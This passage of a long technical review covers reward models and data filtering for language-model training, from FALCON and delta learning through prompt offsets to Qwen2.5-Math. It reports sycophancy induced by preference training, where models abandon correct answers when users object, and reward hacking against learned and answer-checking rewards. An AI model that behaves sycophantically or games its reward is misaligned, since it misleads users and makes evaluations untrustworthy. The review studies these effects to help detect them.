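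A filter can also be tested directly against human labels. In *FALCON*, Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026) generated SQL database queries along with plain-English questions that the queries should answer. Often a question sounded plausible but didn't match its query. The researchers trained a small reward model on about 9,000 examples, half of them deliberately corrupted, to score how well each question matched its query. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and they discarded pairs below 0.6. They compared this filter with others on 181 pairs that people had labelled. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

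| Filter | Good pairs kept, of 153 | Bad pairs kept, of 28 | Bad share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 28 | 15.5% |
| Reward model | 142 | 8 | 5.3% |
| Prompted judge (Llama 3 70B) | 146 | 20 | 12.0% |
| Larger model must reproduce the query | 15 | 2 | 11.8% |
| Fine-tuned generator must reproduce the query | 6 | 0 | 0% |

Lee and colleagues describe this as cutting misaligned examples from 16 to 4 percent while keeping about 93 percent of the good ones. The 4 percent is a share of the original 181 pairs, and misaligned examples make up 5.3 percent of the 150 that remain. The reward model is still easily the best filter in the table, because the two strict ones discard nearly everything. But the test included only 28 bad pairs, so the reward model could plausibly catch anywhere from 53 to 85 percent of bad pairs in a larger sample. The test also doesn't measure how much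 a model gains from training on the cleaner data.

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that can search for evidence before judging. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, it picked the better response 75 percent of the time, against 69 percent for a rival without search. The researchers then had each reward model choose preference pairs and used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The trained model's average over three benchmarks rose from 45.9 to 48.0 with pairs chosen by the more accurate reward model and to 47.1 with pairs chosen by the other. The more accurate model thus selected somewhat better data, but without a run on randomly chosen pairs, it is unclear how much of either gain came from the selection.

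### Preference pairs without scores

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, question whether preference data needs scoring. They started from Tülu 3, an open training recipe in which strong models answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. They instead had a 3-billion-parameter model write every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family write every rejected one, with no scoring. The same 8-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO on these pairs, matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks.

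The rule is often wrong about individual pairs, and even the chosen responses come from a model no stronger than the one in training. Geng and colleagues argue that the model can still improve by learning from the difference within each pair. They tested this with bold section headings, of which Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When both responses in a pair had three, the average barely changed. The experiment supports their hypothesis, but it also shows that training on such pairs can push a trait far beyond its level in the preferred responses.

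Dropping the scores works for preference training but not for supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the responses. In another of these experiments, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. DPO on pairs from weaker models raised this to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same pattern. Training its reasoning model to prefer answers from Qwen3 32B over those from Qwen3 0.6B improved performance in mathematics and coding, but fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B answers lowered performance on every task tested. So delta learning removes the need for a reward model to rank pairs, as NVIDIA does, but doesn't weaken the case for using one to filter dialogues.

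A fixed pair of models may also give weaker data than a varied mix. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), an existing preference mix raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points, while data from three fixed pairs raised it by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Olmo 3's developers used both methods for their 7-billion-parameter chat model. Its preference data contains 125,000 preference pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged using responses from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

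### Biases that outlast the scorer

A filter's biases carry over to the data it selects. Suppose half of all responses use bullet points, which don't affect quality, but the scorer rates those responses half a standard deviation higher. If a developer keeps the top 30 percent, about 64 percent of the responses kept have bullet points. If the next model reproduces that share and the developer filters its outputs in the same way, the share rises to about 77 percent. NVIDIA's pipeline has this loop, since each new chat model generates data for the next.

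A filtered dataset keeps the reward model's bias even after the developer stops using the model. In RLHF, a developer who finds a fault in the reward model can correct it and repeat the training. But someone who downloads a filtered dataset usually gets only the examples that passed, and rescoring them can't recover good examples that the filter removed. Publishing the rejected examples with their scores would solve this. NVIDIA released its reward model and generation pipeline, which at least lets others produce new data and filter it differently.

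Sometimes a filter's rules show plainly which responses it favors. Kim and colleagues prepared comparisons for their reward model by discarding responses with phrases such as "I don't know", which usually came from failed generations. This also removes justified admissions of ignorance. After reinforcement learning against that reward model, their chatbot scored higher for helpfulness and harmlessness, but its honesty score, which partly reflects whether it expresses uncertainty, fell from 65.6 to 62.3 percent. The drop amounts to a handful of questions, and the researchers didn't test whether the filter caused it.

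Filtering can also narrow the range of a dataset. NVIDIA found that Mixtral's responses to real users' prompts got lower helpfulness scores on average than its responses to synthetic ones, and concluded that the real prompts were harder. If scores are comparable across prompts, a single threshold would remove a larger share of the real ones. Lee and colleagues measured a shift in the opposite direction. When they had a judge choose the best wording of each question, the average complexity of the SQL rose from 0.42 to 0.46 on their scale, because simple queries tended to come with poor questions and dropped out.

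The most careful measurement of an inherited bias concerns unscored pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions that they answered correctly, had the user object, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model, the rate rose from 12 percent before DPO to 32 percent after it. Training on only the pairs from the two Qwen models gave 35 percent, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels gave 0.6 percent. Training on only the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

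The explanation lies in what DPO learns from such pairs. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels for a response y is

log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to y. The policy therefore learns whatever distinguishes C from R, including traits that nobody wanted. Qwen3 32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76 percent of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

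In this case the bias came from the models that wrote the responses, and using a judge reduced it, probably because the winning responses came from many models. But a reward model with a consistent preference should introduce bias in the same way, since it too creates a systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses. Inspecting the data might not reveal such a bias. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in the Olmo 3 preference data in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the assistant wrongly gave in. They also tried filtering out the examples that seemed most responsible for the bias, but removing as many as 60,000 had little effect.

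## Choosing data across many prompts

NVIDIA filtered its dialogues with a single score threshold, which meant comparing responses to thousands of different prompts. A reward model can rank the responses to each prompt correctly and still be bad at comparing responses to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures this problem and tests two ways of changing the scores.

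### The prompt offset

Suppose a pool contains two responses to each of two prompts, and a developer wants to keep the best two of the four.

| Response | Score | Score after adding 5 to prompt B | True rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| A2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B1 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| B2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

With the original scores, the developer keeps both responses to prompt A, whose mean rating is 1.5. After adding 5 to both scores for prompt B, the developer keeps both responses to B, whose mean rating is 3.5. Within-prompt accuracy is 100 percent in both cases.

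The Bradley–Terry loss is also the same in both cases, since a constant c(x) added to every score for prompt x cancels:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The loss therefore doesn't constrain this prompt offset. The offset doesn't affect best-of-n or a comparison of two policies on the same prompts. But when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top share, or everything above one threshold, the offset can change which responses are kept. Benchmarks such as RewardBench don't measure the offset because they compare responses to the same prompt.

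*ResponseRank* (2025) describes the same limit in terms of the comparisons in the training data. Scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, connected by similar comparisons. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with code's. Ordinary preference data is even more fragmented, since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The network may connect the prompts, because it uses the same weights to score responses to all of them.

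### What the offset contains in practice

A prompt's average score can be partly predicted from the prompt alone, which would be impossible if offsets were arbitrary. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 prompts and sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models. They averaged the scores and fitted a linear model to predict the average from an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt. For one Bradley–Terry reward model, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Within a single category, such as mathematics or general chat, they explained 19 to 50 percent.

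Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two speculative reasons. Preference datasets usually have many prompts with few responses each, so a network may generalise best by using one scale for all of them. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt. They then used the predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable language model, which worked well. But that task compares models on the same prompt, where the offset cancels, so its success doesn't show that the offsets reflect real differences in quality.

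Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked the offsets against human ratings. In HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses that preceded HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for 26 percent of the variance in helpfulness ratings, but 45 to 65 percent of the variance in scores from 18 reward models and judges. For the study's six main reward models, a prompt's mean score correlated with its mean rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction cut these correlations to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful part of the offset depends on giving the scorer the actual prompt. The offset therefore contains information about quality, along with a lot of variation that the ratings don't share.

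### Measuring the selected set

The Poolwise protocol is a way to evaluate a scorer by the data it selects. Researchers start with a pool of responses that have scores and independent quality labels, keep a fixed share with the highest scores, and report the mean label of the kept set, with within-prompt accuracy reported separately. Fixing the share lets them compare scorers with different scales. A fixed score threshold is harder to transfer between sets of prompts. Thresholds set to keep 30 percent of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half, and for five of the six main models they kept 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2.

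The main test pool has 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. Each response was rated for helpfulness by a single annotator on a scale from 0 to 4. Keeping 30 percent of the pool leaves 454 responses. A random selection of that size would have a mean rating of 2.83, and selecting the highest-rated responses would give 3.73. Selecting with the six main reward models, which all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, gave means of 3.20 to 3.33, or roughly half of the possible gain over random selection.

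### Training on prompt means

Developers can pin down the offset by training on ratings instead of pairs. For one prompt, let e be the error on each response (its score minus its rating) and ē the average error. The mean squared error then splits into two parts:

mean of e² = mean of (e − ē)² + ē².

The first part measures errors in the gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt, and the second measures the error in the prompt's mean score. For prompt B in the example, the original scores of 2 and 1 are both 2 points below the true ratings, so the first part is 0 and the second is 4.

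Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, using three versions of this loss. The correct-mean version used both parts, and the omitted-mean version used only the first. The permuted-mean version used both but gave each prompt the mean rating of another prompt, to test whether even an incorrect target for the mean would help. They trained each version with five random seeds, matching the starting weights and data order, and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

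| Model size | Target for the prompt mean | Mean rating of selected set | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7B | Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7B | Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6B | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6B | Permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6B | Omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct-mean model beat the omitted-mean model by 0.118 rating points and the permuted-mean model by 0.111. At 0.6 billion, the differences were 0.095 and 0.122. The correct-mean model scored higher for every seed. Random selection from this pool gives 2.85, so at 1.7 billion parameters the correct means increased the gain over random selection by nearly a third.

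The omitted-mean model ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better at both sizes, so a developer who relied on within-prompt accuracy would have chosen a worse model for filtering. The comparison favours the correct-mean model in one respect, because all three versions used training settings tuned for the correct-mean loss. But the omitted-mean model's higher within-prompt accuracy suggests that these settings suited it well enough.

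A second experiment included ordinary Bradley–Terry training, with its settings tuned separately. The researchers trained models on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested them on the main HelpSteer pool. When responses to different prompts competed for places, the 1.7-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model selected a set rated 0.180 points lower than the correct-mean model's. When the same two models instead picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the gap was only 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

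### Subtracting the prompt mean

A developer can also remove an unreliable offset by reference centering, which means generating extra responses to each prompt, scoring them, and subtracting their mean score from every candidate's score. The result measures how much better a candidate is than a typical response to the same prompt, and the ranking within each prompt stays the same.

In the example, subtracting each prompt's own mean leaves scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts. The developer then keeps the better response to each prompt, and the kept responses have a mean rating of 3, compared with 1.5 under the original scores and 3.5 under the shifted scores. Centering removes the offsets, so it helps when they are misleading and does harm when they are informative.

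Centering lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected set for all six real reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. They used 12 reference responses per prompt, half from each of two small language models. The largest drop was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, where centering replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had a mean rating of 3.31 and the added ones 2.65, so the set's mean rating fell by about 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 points, or about three quarters of the model's advantage over random selection.

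The reference responses were two to three times as long as the candidates, which might have distorted the means. But subtracting the mean score of a prompt's other rated responses also lowered quality for every model. The researchers then tuned how much of the reference mean to subtract, choosing the amount on one half of the prompts and applying it to the other. The best amount was zero in 11 of 12 cases. For the three of the six reward models that were trained on pairs, subtraction lowered quality by 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their per-prompt offsets were useful even though pairwise training doesn't determine them.

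The result mostly held for other tasks. On the instruction-following test IFEval, centering lowered the pass rate of the selected set by 6 to 11 percentage points. All six candidate responses passed for 218 of the 541 prompts, and none passed for 54, so much of the achievable gain there comes from choosing the right prompts. On summaries of news articles, centering lowered the share of key facts covered for five of the six models, though one of these drops was within the margin of error. On HelpSteer, centering lowered the results for two of Anthropic's Claude models, used as judges, by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

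### Allocation and ordering

A selected set can be worse than the best possible one because it takes too many responses from the wrong prompts, or because the scorer misranks responses to the same prompt. To separate these causes, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski imagine a selector that uses all the ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt, but must take them in the scorer's order, starting from the top. The allocation headroom is the gap between the actual set and this selector's set. The ordering headroom is the remaining gap between this selector's set and the highest-rated responses overall.

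In the example, selecting by the original scores gave a mean rating of 1.5. The imagined selector would take both responses to prompt B and get 3.5, which is also the best possible result, so the allocation headroom is 2 and the ordering headroom is 0. If the scorer ranked B2 above B1 and the developer kept only one response, the selector's best choice would be B2, with a rating of 3. A free choice would give B1, with a rating of 4, so the ordering headroom would be 1.

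For the six reward models on HelpSteer, allocation headroom was 0.36 to 0.48 points, while ordering headroom was only 0.035 to 0.055. Centering doesn't change any within-prompt ranking, so it increases only allocation headroom, which rose to 0.76 for the worst affected model.

These figures may overstate how much of the problem is allocation. The imagined selector can avoid prompts where the scorer's ranking is poor, which keeps the ordering headroom small even though the most accurate reward models still got about a quarter of within-prompt pairs wrong. It also treats one annotator's rating as the truth, so it benefits from ratings that are high by chance, which no scorer could predict. The researchers tried several ways of recalibrating the scores using the reference means or the prompt text, but none clearly beat the raw scores on new prompts.

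### User feedback as a common scale

Ratings are expensive, so in *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to derive a common scale from chatbot users' reactions. They had a language model read users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and sort them into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). After discarding unclear cases, they had 186,000 labelled responses. Their reward model predicts the probabilities that a response's level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Because each label describes a single response, the training loss depends on the offset.

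Peng and colleagues tested the model on 948 responses to different prompts, measuring how often a response that pleased its user outscored one that didn't. It clearly beat reward models trained on pairs, but the test favoured it because the labels came from the same collection of conversations and sorting method as its training data. On RewardBench, its 8-billion-parameter version scored lower than seven of the eight models they compared it with.

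Modrzejewski and Radzikowski later tested the 8-billion-parameter version on HelpSteer. The set it selected had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main models, and centering lowered the mean by 0.165 points. Training for comparability across prompts therefore brought no visible advantage on independent human ratings. This doesn't rule out an advantage in selecting responses that users like, because user satisfaction may differ from annotators' ratings of helpfulness.

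### Agreement overall and agreement within prompts

Conversely, a judge can seem adequate across a whole dataset but be poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across the whole dataset, its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would accept. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

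Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct values, so two thirds of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt ended in ties. Asking it directly which of two responses was better recovered much of the lost information, raising the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 percent on 7,000 pairs. However, 500 of those pairs were easy to judge because they included a deliberately unhelpful response.

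Agreement about which prompts have better responses is valuable for a dataset-wide filter but useless for best-of-n, so the right test depends on the use. Switching tests may still help only modestly when a developer is choosing among existing models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine scorers and found that choosing one by the quality of its selected set, instead of its within-prompt accuracy, gained 0.04 rating points on new prompts. Even this gain disappeared when they excluded 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts don't affect within-prompt accuracy, but their responses can still be among the best or worst in the pool.

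### Whether better-rated data trains a better model

All these results concern the ratings of the selected responses, but developers ultimately want a better model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran only a small test of whether centering the scores helps produce one. They filtered a pool of training data by raw scores and by centered scores, then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,449 preference pairs from each selection. The two selections differed considerably, but two language-model judges showed no preference between the resulting models.

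This result is weak evidence either way. The trained models won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from, so training had hardly any effect for the filter to influence. DPO may also be the wrong test, since Geng and colleagues found that it can work even with weak responses. If the absolute quality of the selected responses matters, it should matter most in supervised fine-tuning.

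Selecting for high ratings could also remove hard prompts. A correct answer to a simple question can earn a 4, while the best available answer to a difficult one might earn a 2, and a dataset-wide filter would keep only the first. The researchers did not test this directly, but their results for prompt length give some reason for concern. They split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a longer and a shorter half. All 17 scorers they tested gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings hardly differed between the halves. A filter based on these scores would remove more responses to long prompts than one based on the human ratings.

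Developers who want to keep every prompt can take the best response to each. On one half of the HelpSteer prompts, the responses that the reward model ArmoRM ranked first for each prompt had a mean rating of 3.24, compared with 3.40 for the 30 percent it ranked highest across all prompts. Accepting a mean rating 0.16 points lower could be reasonable if the model being trained has to handle the difficult prompts that this method keeps. As a compromise, developers can fix the share of the dataset for each topic or level of difficulty and use pooled selection only within those groups.

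## One reward model at three stages of Qwen2.5-Math

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check the result, so developers depend less on a learned score than they do for open-ended requests. Alibaba's Qwen team still trained a reward model for mathematics and used it at three stages: to choose solutions for supervised fine-tuning, as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, and to pick among the finished model's answers. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of this work, which produced Qwen2-Math and then Qwen2.5-Math, each in versions with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

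### How the loop works

1. The current policy writes several solutions to each problem. A program marks each one right or wrong by its final answer, and the team trains a reward model on these labels.
2. The reward model helps choose the solutions that the next policy will imitate in supervised fine-tuning.
3. The improved policy writes new solutions, and the team uses them to train a better reward model.
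4. Reinforcement learning rewards the policy with a combination of the reward model's score and an answer checker's verdict.
5. At inference, the policy writes several answers to a new question and the reward model picks one.

The team trained the second reward model on 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, with six solutions to each. They discarded problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. If k of the six solutions are correct, the training loss is the average Bradley–Terry loss over all k × (6 − k) pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. For example, two correct solutions give eight pairs.

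Yang and colleagues wanted the reward model to give feedback on reasoning and intermediate steps as well as the final answer. But the labels contain no direct information about steps. A solution that reaches the right answer despite a mistake is labeled correct, so the model can learn to spot bad reasoning only to the extent that bad reasoning leads to wrong answers in its training data.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team had about a million problems, some of which a language model had generated by varying existing ones. When a problem had a known answer, they kept the top few solutions that reached it. The generated problems had no answer key, so the team chose an answer by weighted majority vote among the solutions, then kept the solutions with that answer that the reward model scored highest.

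The report doesn't specify the weights, but they are presumably reward model scores. If five of eight solutions give the answer 12 with a weight of 0.2 each, and the other three give 15 with a weight of 0.6 each, the weighted vote picks 15 by 1.8 to 1.0. A reward model that overrates a familiar but wrong method can therefore overturn a correct majority and then select, as training examples, the solutions that use that method.

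Unweighted votes have problems too. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 64 solutions per problem. The most frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of medium frequency could easily be right or wrong.

### Combining the learned score with the checker

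In reinforcement learning, the reward for a solution is

r = σ(0.5 · r_m) + (r_v − 1),

where r_m is the reward model's score and r_v is 1 if the checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so an accepted solution always gets a positive reward and a rejected one a negative reward. For example, an accepted solution with a score of −2 gets 0.27, while a rejected one with a score of 4 gets −0.12.

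The reward model therefore can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one, which prevents the most obvious form of reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes a case without this protection. When a process reward model supplied the whole reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71 to 31 percent.

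The checker can't rank two solutions that it accepts. Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples 32 solutions per problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is right, the learned score alone determines which solutions the policy will produce more often.

The division also magnifies small differences. Four correct solutions with scores of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 get rewards between 0.62 and 0.69, but after normalisation these range from −1.35 to 1.33. The team trained only on the 66,000 problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, so groups with only correct answers were probably rare at first, but would become more common as the policy improved.

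Groups with both right and wrong answers have a subtler problem, because the formula uses the raw score, which has no natural zero. The learned score hardly matters when all solutions to a problem score near 10, where the sigmoid is almost flat, but matters much more when they score near 0.

### Best-of-n against a majority vote

The clearest evidence for the reward model comes from the last stage. Yang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and compared the reward model's choice with a majority vote. The table gives average scores on seven English benchmarks for the Qwen2.5-Math models, with and without the ability to run Python code.

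| Policy | Single answer | Majority vote | Reward model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| 7B | 62.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| 72B | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| 1.5B with Python | 60.8 | 64.8 | 70.8 |
| 7B with Python | 67.4 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| 72B with Python | 72.6 | 75.4 | 76.8 |

Without Python, the reward model's advantage over voting shrinks from 3.9 points for the smallest policy to 0.6 for the largest. The same 72-billion-parameter reward model scored all of them, so some of the gain for the small policies probably comes from using a much larger model. For the 72-billion-parameter policy without Python, voting beat the reward model on two of the seven benchmarks. On one, a set of multiple-choice science questions, voting scored 84.9, the reward model's choice 80.1 and a single answer 80.8.

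A later paper by the Qwen team, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), reports that at least one of the 7-billion-parameter policy's eight answers was right 74.7 percent of the time. This is the upper limit for any method of choosing among the eight. The reward model achieved about half of the possible improvement over a single answer, and voting achieved a little over a quarter.

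The largest gains were on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition. With Python, the 7-billion-parameter policy solved 6 in a single attempt, 14 by voting among 256 answers, and 21 by using the answer the reward model scored highest. Using the reward model with only 64 answers also solved 21.

### Separating the reward model from data and scale

Yang and colleagues credit much of the progress between the two generations to data. Even before fine-tuning, the Qwen2.5-Math base models scored 5.0 to 6.3 points higher than their predecessors on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The team attributes this to the pretraining corpus, which grew from 700 billion tokens to over a trillion. But they also started from newer general-purpose models, so the gain can't be credited to the corpus alone. They attribute the strong competition results to difficult problems in the pretraining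 data, and the better Chinese results to Chinese training data.

The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched the previous 72-billion-parameter one, which the team attributes to better data and training methods.

The report includes no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning runs without the reward model, so the reward model's contribution to those two stages is unknown. Only the best-of-n results measure its value directly. The first reward model also influenced the second generation's corpus, because it was used to train Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which wrote part of that corpus.

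### Errors that survive every stage

Using the same reward model at all three stages can reinforce its mistakes at each one. Suppose it gives high scores to solutions that skip a difficult step but sound confident. Fine-tuning teaches the policy to write more of these solutions, and reinforcement learning favours them whenever their answers are right. At inference, the reward model selects the most confident-sounding solution from samples that already include many like it. A high score at this stage is not independent evidence of a good solution, because the earlier stages trained the policy to get high scores from the same model.

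Retraining the reward model corrects some of its mistakes. If it favours solutions that skip steps, and skipping steps often leads to wrong answers on problems with an answer key, many of those solutions will be labelled incorrect in the new training data. But if the answers are still right, the solutions will be labelled correct, and the reward model will again be trained to favour skipping steps.

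The checker's errors can also carry over from training to evaluation. Yang and colleagues used final answers to label the reward model's training data and to reward the policy, and their checker for reinforcement learning was similar to the one in their evaluation. If a checker rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, it could distort the training, and an evaluation with a similar checker might not reveal the distortion. The policy could also raise its score just by learning which format the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

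Wrong reasoning with a right answer is harder to fix, because even a perfect answer checker would accept it. In an olympiad problem from the report's appendix, the task is to decide whether, for a certain kind of polynomial P, the digit sums of k and P(k) could be both even or both odd for every positive integer k. Qwen2-Math correctly answers no, but its argument depends on a number and its digit sum always having the same parity, which is false for 10, whose digit sum is 1.

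Such cases are common. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged that 26 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning. The researchers used a process reward model to discard half of these right-answer solutions, which removed 66 percent of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50 percent of the flawed ones, so the filter lowered the flawed share only from 26 to about 18 percent.

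Best-of-n tests can miss a reward model's weakness at finding wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5-Math reward model with a new process reward model of the same size. The two scored almost the same on the best-of-8 test, at 68.9 and 69.3. On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none, they scored 38.9 and 78.3. The older model still beat several process reward models, despite never being trained on step labels.

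Zhang and colleagues also trained process reward models on three kinds of step label. Labels from repeated attempts to finish a solution gave the highest best-of-8 score, followed by labels from a language model and then human labels. The order was reversed on ProcessBench, where the scores were 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5 respectively. The best-of-8 scores differed by only a point, but a developer who relied on them would have chosen the model that was worst at finding errors.

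### Random rewards and leaked test problems

Experiments in 2025 cast doubt on another common way to judge a reward, training a policy on it and checking whether test scores rise. In *Spurious Rewards*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Noisy rewards also worked nearly as well as clean ones for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 72.0 percent when researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions and 75.9 percent without noise.

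Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem's text and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen models, neither model did so for any problem.

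Yang and colleagues had tried to remove test problems by looking for shared runs of 13 words and high overall overlap. The leak probably has more than one source. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B could already complete 21.2 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and the mathematics version could complete more than twice as many.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made them much worse. The team also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format. The base model did far worse with this format than without it, and training mostly brought it back to the level it had reached without the format.

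Random rewards can have an effect because GRPO limits how far an update can change a token's probability, here to 20 percent in either direction. On average, this limit pushes the probability back up after a fall of more than 20 percent and back down after a rise of more than 20 percent. A probability of 0.85 can't rise that much without exceeding 1, so only the upward push remains. Wu and colleagues argue that this strengthens memorised answers, whose tokens already have high probabilities.

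Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the model's existing strength, and argues that the paper's training data doesn't overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That is a weak reply to evidence about test problems, because a list of sources can't rule out copies on web pages. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides better evidence against memorisation as the only cause. It reports training an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on prompts of random tokens, and the results depended sharply on whether mathematics instructions accompanied the tokens. The paper suggests that random updates can make an existing ability more usable.

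Whichever explanation is right, a higher MATH-500 score after reinforcement learning is poor evidence that the reward was accurate. This weakens any claim that Qwen2.5-Math's reinforcement learning results show that its reward model is good. To judge the reward, researchers also need a run with random rewards and a test that the model can't have seen.

The best-of-n results are more robust, because choosing at random among eight answers brings no gain. But a reward model built from the same contaminated family might recognise memorised answers. Minerva Math provides a check, because its 272 problems show little sign of having leaked. When given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one. On this set, the reward model beat voting in five of six comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on leaked problems, although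 a 1.1-point lead amounts to only three questions.

### From checking answers to checking proofs

By the time of these experiments, many developers had stopped using learned rewards for mathematics. Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with popularising verifiable rewards, which most open reasoning models now use. These rewards do not penalise flawed reasoning behind right answers, and they cannot score proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to a learned scorer for proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that lists a proof's faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

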